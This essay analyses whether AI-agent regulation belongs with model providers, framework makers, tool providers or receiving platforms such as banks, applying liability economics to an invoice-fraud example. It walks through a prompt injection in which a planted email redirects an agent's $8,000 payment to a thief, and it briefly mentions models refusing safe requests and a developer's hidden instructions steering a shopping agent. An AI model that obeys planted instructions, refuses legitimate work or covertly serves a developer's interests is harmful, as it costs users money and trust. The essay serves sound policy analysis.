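# Where to regulate AI agents: the model, the framework, the tools or the receiving platform

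## How an AI agent acts, and the four points where law can reach it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can read a company's inbox, look up an order, fill in a web form and pay a bill, working out the steps as it goes. Each of those actions usually involves several companies: the one that trained the model, the one that wrote the software around it, the ones that supply the email or search services it uses, and the bank, shop or website where the action takes effect. Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from agents, or to decide who pays for it, have to choose among these companies.

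There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's digital technology and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, all of which include autonomy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful distinction for legal purposes between the human user's "goal autonomy" to set the aim and the agent's "solution autonomy" to choose the means. So the user has usually not approved the steps that led to the result.

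### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a human. The loop requires four components: a model, a harness, tools and an environment.

The model turns text into more text. It can write "pay this invoice", but it cannot move money itself. Its maker, the model provider, can offer it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Every request then runs through the provider's computers. Alternatively, the provider can publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. After releasing such an open-weight model, the provider cannot see how people use it or switch it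 off.

The harness, or agent framework, is the software around the model that gives it memory, instructions, permissions and a loop in which to act. It carries out or blocks the actions the model proposes. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, divides an agent into eight layers, one of which determines when "a proposed model action" may "become an external action". Frameworks also account for much of an agent's ability. Liu cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, raised its score on a set of programming problems from 48.1% to 95.1%.

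Tools are the services an agent uses to act, such as email, search or accounting software. Developers used to write a separate connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces those connections with a common standard, which AAIF, the Linux Foundation's body for agent software, calls "one shared contract". Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and later gave it to the foundation. The July 2026 release notice from Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of MCP's main software kits.

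The standard that carries so much of this traffic is a format with no operator who could refuse anything, so it does not give the law a fifth place to put a rule. IMDA does suggest that organisations filter data and log actions at that layer. But *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes the protocol's own documentation as saying that MCP cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level". Even checking who is making a request is optional. Any safeguard therefore depends on whoever runs the software at either end.

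Anthropic's fourth component, the environment, covers where the agent runs and which systems it can reach. Many of those systems belong to someone else, such as a bank, a shop, a website operator or a cloud host. The receiving platform is the company that owns the system where an action takes effect.

### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells its agent to pay an $8,000 invoice from a regular supplier. The framework sends the model this instruction, together with standing rules and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to search the inbox. The framework runs the search through the email tool and includes the results in its next message to the model. Among them is an email, apparently from the supplier, saying that it has changed banks and that payments must go to a new account. The model proposes a payment of $8,000 to that account.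 The framework passes the proposal to a payment tool, which sends an order to the firm's bank, and the bank pays the money into the account, which belongs to a thief.

This is a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives the owner's words and the thief's words as one stream of text. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward ten messages to a stranger. The company trains its models to recognise such patterns, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but acknowledges that even together these measures don't guarantee protection. The invoice email is arguably a harder case than Anthropic's, because suppliers do change banks and the wording doesn't have to look like an attack.

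If the firm uses a model through an API, the *model provider* receives the owner's instruction, the email and the proposed payment, which is more information than any other outside company gets. It does not know which account is the supplier's, and it may not know whether the tool labelled "pay" moves real money or belongs to a developer's test. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used in a particular framework with particular tools. The provider can still train the model to stop and ask when an email changes payment details, scan traffic for known attacks, and close the accounts of abusive customers. If the model is open-weight, the provider can only train it, and anyone who downloads it can undo that training by training it further.

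The *framework maker* wrote the code through which everything passes, so that code is a good place for a check. It could hold a list of approved accounts and reject payments to any other account, however persuasive the email. IMDA prefers fixed rules of this kind to written instructions in the prompt, which a model may bypass or "forget". It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments. Approval would probably help less here than it sounds, because the owner expects to pay this supplier $8,000, sees the right name and amount on the screen, and clicks yes. A bigger difficulty is that the maker may not run the code. If the framework sits on the firm's own computer, the maker can't see what the agent does, and the firm can turn the checks off.

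The *tool providers* here are the email service and the payment service. The email service holds the planted message and could flag it as a forgery, but it can't know that an agent will act on it. The payment service receives a payee, an account number and an amount, but not the email that explains the new number. It could notice that the account is new and ask for confirmation. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by letting a tool respond to a request by asking for input and waiting for a reply. Supabase, a database company, says in the release notice that it wants its tools to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. However, the tool provider relies on the framework to pass the question to a person. Some agents can also bypass the tool provider by operating a browser as a person would, logging in to the bank's website and making the payment there.

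The *bank* knows the most about the money but the least about why the firm is paying. It has an order for $8,000, an account number, the firm's payment history and its customer's identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that know-your-customer rules already oblige banks to identify the people they serve, so an agent's actions at a bank can be traced to a user by default. The bank could compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, delay a first payment to a new account, or refuse it. It can do this whichever model and framework the firm has chosen, and without knowing that an agent placed the order. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which are mechanisms for undoing an agent's actions, but a rollback would recover the $8,000 only if it came before the thief emptied the account.

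One way to assign responsibility is to follow the order of the messages. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the model as merely recommending, and holds the agent software responsible for accepting the recommendation and activating the tool, and the tool responsible for allowing access. In the invoice case, this puts most of the responsibility on the framework. The payment tool worked as advertised, so the firm would have no complaint against it. The scheme clearly identifies who took the last step, but it is less helpful for deciding who could have known that the account number was wrong, which matters more for preventing the next theft.

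### The firm that put the agent to work

The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The European Union's AI Act uses the word in roughly this way, for whoever uses a system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which applies the Act's terms to 1,901 AI incidents, treats people who use a system in their private lives as a separate group. Reed and colleagues use the terms differently. They call the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use the "deployer", and the firm at the end of the chain the "user". In the invoice case, the user in the everyday sense is the owner who typed the instruction. The supplier, which is still waiting for its money, is what Reed and colleagues call a recipient, someone who experiences the agent's action without any part in producing it.

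The firm chose the agent, gave it access to the bank account and set its permissions. It could also have telephoned the supplier. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do, and most people would start from that view. It is harder to decide whether anyone else should also be accountable. Reed and colleagues give a reason to think so. Users understand their own purposes best, but they may never learn of weaknesses that companies further up the chain have found, often because those companies keep them confidential. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users who lacked practical control. How far to hold third parties responsible is a question of economics as well as fairness, because it depends on who can prevent a loss most cheaply.

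### Companies in several positions, and frameworks with no company

A single company, such as a cloud host, can occupy more than one of the four points. Suppose the small firm rents a server and runs its agent there. As the seller of that computing, the host sees a customer account, a bill and some measure of processor use, but knows nothing about the invoices. Its main power is to shut the whole machine down. If the owner then asks the agent to tidy up the firm's IT, and the agent orders the host to delete a database, the host is also a receiving platform. It sees that specific command and can refuse it while leaving everything else running. A statute that used only the term "cloud providers" would leave unclear which of these powers it covered.

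Other companies hold nearly every position in the chain. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, trains the Hy models, makes a coding agent called CodeBuddy, sells cloud computing and runs the messaging app WeChat. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy may read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact the network. A company like Tencent can see much more of the chain than any one of its parts could alone, and a rule at any of the four points would apply to it.

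At the other extreme, a framework may have no company behind it. OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, is open-source software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code and disclaims any warranty. IMDA warns that it launched with limited security controls and that its default settings are permissive. OpenClaw is hardly an exception, since ten of the systems that Liu compares carry open-source licences and four are closed. If the small firm had run OpenClaw with an open-weight model on its own computer, nobody at the model or framework point would have been watching when the $8,000 left, but the email service, the payment service and the bank would still have been involved.

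### Duties, liability and refusal

After choosing which point to regulate, lawmakers must choose a legal instrument. They can impose a duty that applies before anything goes wrong, so that a regulator can punish a company for breaching it even if nobody has lost money. For example, a law might require every framework that can make payments to ship with a list of approved accounts. The AI Act works largely in this way, assigning obligations to different participants in the supply of an AI system.

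Liability after harm lets the company choose its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the AI Act alongside the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to the makers of defective software and components. The same paper proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that whoever controls a failed layer can be held liable. That would work well for a payment tool that sent $80,000 instead of $8,000. With the planted email, it is hard to say which layer failed, because the email arrived, the tool worked and the bank followed its customer's order. One could call the model defective for treating the email as genuine, but a human bookkeeper might have done the same.

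The remaining instrument is refusal of service. A *right* to refuse lets a bank turn down a payment without breaking its contract with the firm, and a *duty* to refuse obliges it to do so in defined circumstances. Refusal stops the payment as it is being made, but mistaken refusals harm honest customers whose real suppliers have changed banks. The instruments overlap in practice, because a bank that must repay stolen money will soon start refusing doubtful payments even if no law requires it to. A legislature could also apply different instruments to different parties, such as advance duties to model providers and liability to banks.

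### Four tests for comparing the points

*Enforceability* is whether an authority can find the responsible party, check what it did, and make it comply with an order or pay a fine. An authority can revoke a bank's licence, but a volunteer who contributes code to a framework from another country has no licence to lose. Enforcement also needs records, and the NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none.

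*Evasion* is how easily the people a rule targets can avoid the point where it applies. The important measure is the point's reach, the share of agent activity that still passes through it after some people have avoided it. Evasion hardly arises in the invoice case, because the thief did not run the agent and the firm would have welcomed a check. But a criminal who deploys an agent to commit fraud can use an open-weight model and strip the safeguards out of an open-source framework, though he will probably still need a bank account to collect the money. A rule applied at one point can therefore work well against accidents but poorly against deliberate misuse.

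*Cost to innovation* covers compliance costs, delays, and the products that nobody builds as a result. Fixed costs are harder on a two-person team than on a large company that can spread them over millions of customers. Some of the burden also falls on users, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves little work. Anthropic also finds that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests.

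*Allocation of liability* concerns who ends up with the loss, whether that party could have prevented it, and whether it can pay. Holding a party liable compensates nobody if it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too hard to reach to pay. If no rule shifts the loss, the small firm bears the $8,000 and presumably still owes its supplier another $8,000. Moving the whole sum to any one company would make that company answer for things outside its knowledge and control, as Reed and colleagues object. Dividing the sum among all the companies is fairer in principle, but working out each one's share could easily cost more than the invoice.

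## When the law should hold a third party responsible: the economic theory

The economic case for holding third parties responsible begins with people who cause more harm than a court can make them pay for. The thief is the obvious person to repay the stolen $8,000, and if courts could always find thieves and collect from them, lawmakers would have little reason to involve the model provider, the framework maker, the payment service or the bank.

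### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

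In the model, x is the cost of a company's precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company that is strictly liable but owns only y, which is less than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. An extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little on care.

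Suppose, with invented figures, that a framework maker has assets of $4 million and its software has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. A $300,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would save society 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, but it would save the maker only 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, so a maker liable for any harm it causes would not install it. Shavell finds that a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, works better here. Installing the safeguard would then free the maker from all liability, which is worth 10% of $4 million, or $400,000, so it would pay the $300,000. If the maker had only $2 million, it would not install the safeguard under either rule.

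Shavell considers several remedies, and each has a drawback. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay the whole expected loss through premiums, but if the insurer can't observe precautions, a fully insured company has even less reason to take them. A minimum level of assets shuts out small companies that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause. Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what to require. The remaining civil remedy is to extend liability to someone else who has assets at stake and some control over the wrongdoer. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, explores requiring agents with no traceable owner to hold their own capital, but concedes that registration would mostly catch agents that already obey the law.

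A licensed bank can pay for an $8,000 theft, and so can the largest model providers. Tool providers range from large email companies to individual programmers. A volunteer who maintains an open-source framework may have almost nothing a court could take.

### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Having money is a poor reason by itself for making someone pay. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise private parties who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by withholding their cooperation. He called this gatekeeper liability, and applied it to people such as the lawyers and accountants whose services a fraudulent company needs. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions:

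- Workable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves fail to deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and wherever else they might go.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more difficult.

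Whether direct penalties fail depends on who the wrongdoer is, so this condition does little to help choose between regulating the model, the framework, the tools or the receiving platform. Direct penalties clearly fail against an invoice thief in another country, but not against a firm that carelessly gives its agent too much access, because a court can find the firm and, in the invoice case, the firm has already lost its own money.

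Private incentives vary more. A model provider that sells to thousands of businesses suffers if its model becomes known for following instructions planted in emails, which is presumably one reason Anthropic hires outside testers. A bank wants customers to trust it, but when the customer bears the loss, a theft does the bank little harm beyond a complaint. A volunteer who maintains a free framework gains only reputation from making it safer.

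The four points differ most in reliability, since a fraudster can replace a model or a framework more easily than the bank account that collects the money. Zittrain described a similar problem in file sharing, where newer programs had no central service for a court to shut down. He expected lawmakers to turn to the software's developers, and perhaps to require programs that could be recalled or altered after installation. An open-source framework poses the same problem, since anyone may legally publish a copy without the recall mechanism.

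Badly designed liability can discourage detection. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) describes an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a strictly liable firm may avoid looking for misconduct, because whatever it finds raises its chance of being held responsible. Zittrain gives an example from the early internet. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a mere distributor of what its users posted, believing that it could not screen the material. In 1995 another court held a rival, Prodigy, to the stricter standard for publishers because it did screen, and acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision by statute. A similar rule for agents would favour tool providers that keep minimal logs, a practice the NSA already finds common. One solution in Kraakman's survey is to penalise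 firms that fail to monitor reasonably, and to add some strict liability so that they still bear the cost of the remaining harm.

Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. Whistleblowers report suspected wrongdoing, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones know a client well enough to supervise its conduct. A bank that refuses a payment because the name doesn't match the account is a bouncer. A model provider or framework maker that follows an agent's work step by step is closer to a chaperone, and needs more judgment than the bank does.

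Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, shows that a duty to report is awkward to combine with a gatekeeper's other duties, even though it seems the lightest of them. He examines a proposal, modelled on money-laundering rules, to give gatekeepers immunity if they report their suspicions to a regulator. If the immunity is narrow, reporting is an extra burden, and the report may even be used against the gatekeeper as proof that it had seen warning signs. If the immunity is broad, a gatekeeper that has filed its report has less reason to keep checking. Tuch still supports the proposal. But a report would usually come too late to stop a payment that clears within seconds, so someone has to be able to refuse the payment.

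### The least-cost avoider

Several companies may satisfy Kraakman's conditions at once. The usual way to choose among them is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

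In the invoice case, this may well be the firm. A phone call to the supplier would have taken a few minutes and exposed the fraud. But the owner had no particular reason to call, and an agent would be of little use if owners had to check every payment. The comparison therefore has to include the cost of knowing when a precaution is needed.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) accept the principle as a starting point but show that its application to AI is contestable. If a system gives false medical advice, its developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the answer, and the user could have checked it. They favour holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures, and the end user responsible for intentional misuse. A planted email fits neither category, because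 the misuse is intentional but comes from an outsider rather than the end user.

They also argue that rules applied early in the chain are blunter, because companies there know less about how people use a system. An email announcing new bank details may be invoice fraud or routine business, depending on who sent it. A model provider that blocked every such change would stop many honest payments. A bank that can compare the payee with the registered owner of the account has a better chance of telling honest payments from fraudulent ones.

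### Observing a network and cutting people off from it

Often one company has the best information and another has the most precise power to refuse. Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguished the power to gather information from the power to refuse in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a study of how governments use global networks against one another. In networks such as the internet, or the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, a few hubs handle much of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can gather information about the people who use it (the "panopticon effect") or stop others from using it (the "chokepoint effect").

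To observe or exclude others through a hub, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions suited to that use. In financial messaging, the United States, acting with its allies, could do both. In internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other states out of the network. A government that can observe people through a company therefore can't always exclude them through it.

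A model provider sees more of what an AI agent does than a bank does, but closing a firm's account stops its legitimate work along with the fraud, whereas a bank can refuse a single payment. A tool provider can see and block some activity within its own service. The maker of a framework that runs on the customer's computer can do neither unless it designs the software to report back. The panopticon effect also has a drawback, because a company with a duty to look for fraud has to read its customers' business correspondence.

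Jurisdiction may change which party a smaller country should hold responsible. Farrell and Newman observe that hubs cluster in the advanced economies, especially the United States. A country whose firms all rent American models may have little power over the model providers, but it can regulate the banks it licenses.

Scholars disagree about how long hubs last. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs become more entrenched because newcomers connect to whatever everyone else already uses. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom they criticise, expect several hubs to compete and the gaps between them to fill over time. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. A downloaded open-weight model looks more like one of those goods than like a bank messaging system, so the chokepoint effect for models is probably weaker than the size of the leading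 providers suggests.

### A worked comparison with invented figures

A small calculation shows how these considerations pull against each other. Every figure in it is invented. Suppose that thieves commit 10,000 invoice frauds a year against firms that use agents, at $8,000 each, for a total loss of $80 million. The value of a duty at any one point is

net benefit = reach × share stopped × loss − cost.

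Reach is the share of frauds that pass through the point. The share stopped is the fraction of those frauds that the safeguard prevents. The cost includes running the safeguard and wrongly blocking lawful actions.

| Point (all figures invented) | Reach | Share stopped | Loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit | Cost per fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 0.90 | 0.30 | $21.6m | $6m | $15.6m | $2,222 |
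| Framework maker | 0.60 | 0.50 | $24.0m | $8m | $16.0m | $2,667 |
| Tool provider | 0.70 | 0.50 | $28.0m | $8m | $20.0m | $2,286 |
| Bank | 0.95 | 0.60 | $45.6m | $20m | $25.6m | $3,509 |

The bank ranks first even though its safeguard costs the most, both in total and per fraud prevented. The model provider's safeguard costs the least per fraud prevented but misses most frauds. Anyone who took "least-cost avoider" to mean the party with the lowest cost per fraud prevented would choose the model provider and give up $10 million a year.

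Much of the bank's cost would probably fall on honest customers. If delays to lawful payments made up $12 million of its $20 million cost, at $50 a delay, the bank would be delaying 240,000 lawful payments a year to stop 5,700 fraudulent ones, or about 42 for each fraud.

Some firms might respond to those delays by moving their payments to services outside the rule, which would reduce the bank's reach. If its cost stayed at $20 million, the bank would lose first place to the tool provider once its reach fell below about 0.83. At a reach of 0.5, its safeguard would prevent only $24 million of losses, leaving a net benefit of $4 million, the lowest of the four. A bank with fewer payments to check would presumably spend less, but even if its cost fell in proportion to its reach, the net benefit at 0.5 would be about $13.5 million, still the lowest.

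Under the original figures, the bank's duty leaves $34.4 million of losses. If the law adds a tool duty and the two safeguards fail independently, the tool provider catches 35% of those losses, or about $12 million, at a cost of $8 million. The added duty is therefore worth only about $4 million, compared with $20 million on its own.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the tool provider caught only frauds that the bank would have stopped anyway, its duty would waste the whole $8 million. If it caught entirely different ones, the duty would add $20 million. Assuming independence also makes larger combinations of duties look better than they are. On these figures, duties on the model provider, framework maker and tool provider together, with none on the bank, would yield about $31.4 million, compared with $29.6 million for the bank and tool provider. But the duties on the model provider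 and framework maker can fail together, whereas the bank looks at different evidence. A convincing email may well deceive the model and get past the framework too, and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computer is likely to use an open-source framework, so it escapes both duties.

The calculation also treats the thieves' behavior as fixed. Once they learn that banks compare names, some will open accounts in names very close to the supplier's, and the safeguard will stop a smaller share of thefts. Others will give up, which would make the safeguard more valuable than calculated. The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as the loss of private correspondence.

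### When contracts undo the law's choice

Lawmakers may not have to identify the best company to hold responsible, because companies can move losses among themselves by contract. Economists associate this point with Ronald Coase. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm has a one in a thousand chance each year of losing $8,000, an expected loss of $8, and that the payment service could halve that chance by adding a check costing $2. If the law makes the bank repay victims, the bank gains by paying the service any amount less than $4 to add the check. If the law leaves the loss with the firm, the firm gains by doing the same. The service adds the check either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

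*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) gives a formal version, the Equivalence Principle, for a company that hires a contractor to prevent accidents. After an accident, a regulator imposes a total fine F, of which the contractor owes a share α. The company pays the contractor t_N if there is no accident and t_A if there is one. The contractor therefore gains t_N − t_A + αF by avoiding an accident, and works harder until the extra effort costs more than that. If the regulator raises α, the company can narrow the gap between t_N and t_A to offset the increase, so the contractor's effort depends only on the total fine and not on how it is split.

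That result depends on the company leaving the contractor with enough money to pay. Pommey drops this assumption, and the equivalence no longer holds. Any part of the fine that the contractor can't pay goes uncollected, so the pair expect a smaller penalty, and effort falls as the contractor's share of the fine, α, rises. When the company has most of the bargaining power, a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should fine the company alone. When two partners share the work of prevention and either may be unable to pay, the best split is nearly equal, with a slightly larger share for the partner with more assets. Otherwise, the partners would arrange for the money left after an accident to go to whichever of them faced the smaller fine.

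Companies appear to exploit this. Pommey cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, which found that large firms prefer to buy inputs that are dangerous to make from small firms with few assets. A large software company could likewise leave a risky payment tool to a developer with few assets, and a rule that applied only to the tool provider would give the large company a reason to do so.

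Kraakman's survey concludes that the allocation of liability makes little difference to efficiency when both sides can pay and can bargain at low cost. The second condition can fail even when both sides are solvent. A small firm accepts its bank's standard terms without bargaining, and those terms may shift back to the firm a loss that the law had placed on the bank, unless the law forbids such terms. Sometimes the firm has nobody to bargain with, as when it downloads a free framework whose licence disclaims all warranties. The supplier waiting for its money has no contract with the model provider either.

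### One responsible party or several

Lawmakers can also make several companies liable for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares through a right of contribution. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the $8,000 to the bank, 30% to the payment service and 20% to the framework maker. The firm collects $8,000 from the bank, and the bank recovers $2,400 from the payment service. If the framework maker has no money, the companies that can pay cover its $1,600. If each company owed only its own share, the firm would lose that $1,600.

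For the victim firm, this resembles a rule that makes the bank alone liable, because the firm recovers its money from the bank. But under a bank-only rule, the payment service has no reason to improve unless the bank pays or pressures it to, while contribution gives it a reason of its own, though a weaker one than if it bore the whole loss. Stopping a fraud saves the payment service $2,400, so it would reject a check that costs $3,000 per fraud prevented, even though the check saves $8,000 in total. Basing the shares on fault would help, because a company that had taken proper care would then owe nothing.

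Shared liability makes most sense where companies need one another's information. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticises earlier theory for assuming either a single gatekeeper or several that can each prevent fraud alone. He compares interdependent gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury. In the invoice case, the agent's software could record that the account number came from an email received that morning, and the payment service could pass this on to the bank. The bank could then hold the payment, which it would have had little reason to do on the account number alone. In a later article, Tuch proposes encouraging gatekeepers to share information, since none of them may suspect anything until they do.

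Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint and several liability for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, because every company in the chain should have a reason to prevent it. For invoice fraud, the main objection is still the cost of working out each company's share. Fixed percentages, settled in bulk between banks and payment services, would avoid most of that cost, but a careful company would pay the same share as a careless one.

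## Who argues for which point, and the replies

Most people who propose rules for agents start from a particular harm, and that harm largely explains which company they want to regulate. Those who fear that a model could help someone build a biological weapon want to regulate the model provider. Those who worry about what an agent does inside a business focus on the framework, and an official who works on payments focuses on payments. Few claim that regulating one point is enough, so they disagree mainly about where the heaviest duty belongs.

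### Model providers

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) write that the EU AI Act treats models separately because only a few companies train the most capable ones, and a safeguard built into a model reaches every product that uses it. A dangerous property of a model carries over into the systems built on it, so dealing with it once in the model takes less work than dealing with it in each system. Every small firm that uses the model is then protected without having to do anything.

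Providers also tend to learn about dangerous abilities first. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, finds the clearest statement of this view in a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei wants technical testing and auditing of the most advanced models, with releases blocked or reversed when a model isn't safe enough. The argument is most persuasive for rare, irreversible harms. If a model can help someone design a weapon, that work may never involve a bank or website that could notice it.

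Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that obey the law. The Regulatory Review's survey of recent scholarship, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal actions even when refusing frustrated their owners' goals. O'Keefe's group expects future agents to work out which laws apply, so that nobody has to translate each statute into code. Such an agent would refuse to help its owner commit invoice fraud, but it would still pay the $8,000 to the thief, because paying what looks like a supplier's bill is legal.

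In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also argue for upstream rules, but would apply them to the company rather than the model. They object to laws that cover only models above a certain size. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. OpenAI's o1 models, released at about the same time, performed better by using more computing for each answer. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many leading models at writing code.

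Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or computing wasted when a training run fails and restarts. Two states could adopt the same threshold, answer these questions differently, and regulate different models. A company whose model was just above the threshold would also have a reason to choose an accounting method that put the model below it.

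Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research or computing, which they expect to cover five to ten American firms. Regulators could then examine everything those firms do, including their precautions against sabotage by their own staff, which no test of a model would reveal. This is especially useful for agents because a large developer often makes the framework as well as the model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the software around a model now contributes to both its abilities and its risks.

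The objection to the Carnegie plan is that it leaves out companies below its spending threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that laws limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies build or deploy. A start-up that spends very little on research can rent a leading model and give it access to customers' bank accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly answer that they confine their proposal to new risks from the most advanced systems, such as large cyberattacks, and don't rule out other laws for ordinary misuse. But most agents that lose someone's money will probably come from companies the proposal doesn't cover.

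Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that upstream rules are blunt, an objection that applies to any rule for model providers. A model that can find a security hole is useful both to an attacker and to the company that wants to fix the hole, and a restriction would stop both. Curl and Rozenshtein also cite a test in which models sometimes refused clearly safe requests because the requests mentioned a sensitive subject. An agent that did the same would abandon legitimate work halfway through.

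*Regulating AI Agents* adds that new risks can appear later, when someone gives an agent a new permission. Wang says a provider usually can't see the contract behind a business action, the status of the other party, the firm's chain of approval or the commercial damage if the action goes wrong. Wang calls the result "authority without consequence", because the provider would decide and the customer would bear the consequences.

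These objections are much stronger against some model rules than others. A blunt rule is a problem when the same behaviour helps one customer and harms another, as with security research. Hardly any customer wants a model that forwards private messages to a stranger because of instructions in an email, so a duty to train models against prompt injection rules out few uses that customers want.

### Framework makers

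Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a management scholar, argue that oversight should shift towards the "orchestration layer", the part of the framework that coordinates models, tools and often other agents. A framework can combine several models, each too small to fall under the EU's rules for models, into an agent as risky as one built on a large model.

Their best example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A mistake could disable many machines. Yet the AI Act doesn't list installing updates as a high-risk use, and its duties for models fall on whoever trained the model, not on the company that assembled the agent. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* similarly objects that agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements, which were not written to address prompt injection.

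Hacker and Holweg therefore consider a new legal category for general-purpose agents. Whoever assembled one would take on duties like those of a model provider, adapted to matters such as the safe use of tools. They then mostly argue against the idea, saying that most of the risk still comes from the model and that the burden would fall on many small companies that build agents with rented models. They also expect cybersecurity and product liability law to cover part of the problem. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, a much milder position than the "fundamental shift" in their abstract.

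Their actual proposals mostly place duties on other parties. One would require deployers to review agents in high-risk work at set minimum intervals and document the results. Another would make clear that a deployer who uses a general agent for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider, even in fields such as medical devices where the original maker's intention normally decides the matter. A third would require model providers to give such deployers the information they need.

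The other three proposals concern contracts. Hacker and Holweg would confirm that an agent can make a binding contract without a person reviewing it, and would list transactions that no agent may conclude alone, perhaps including those above €1 million. They would also introduce a "traffic light" that shows how much authority an agent has. Suppose a firm limits its agent to orders of up to €5,000, and the agent orders €20,000 of office chairs. The firm would have to honour the order unless the seller knew, or should have known, of the limit. If the agent carried a machine-readable certificate stating the limit, the seller's computer could reject the order. The check would then take place on the receiving platform, even though the deployer set the limit.

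A stronger argument for regulating framework makers is that sometimes only they know what is happening. In an example from The Regulatory Review, a developer uses instructions the customer never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, a law professor, calls such developers "shadow principals" and would extend duties of loyalty to deal with them. The model provider might see the instructions but wouldn't know about the commercial arrangement, and the shop has no reason to complain.

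### Rules that run alongside the agent

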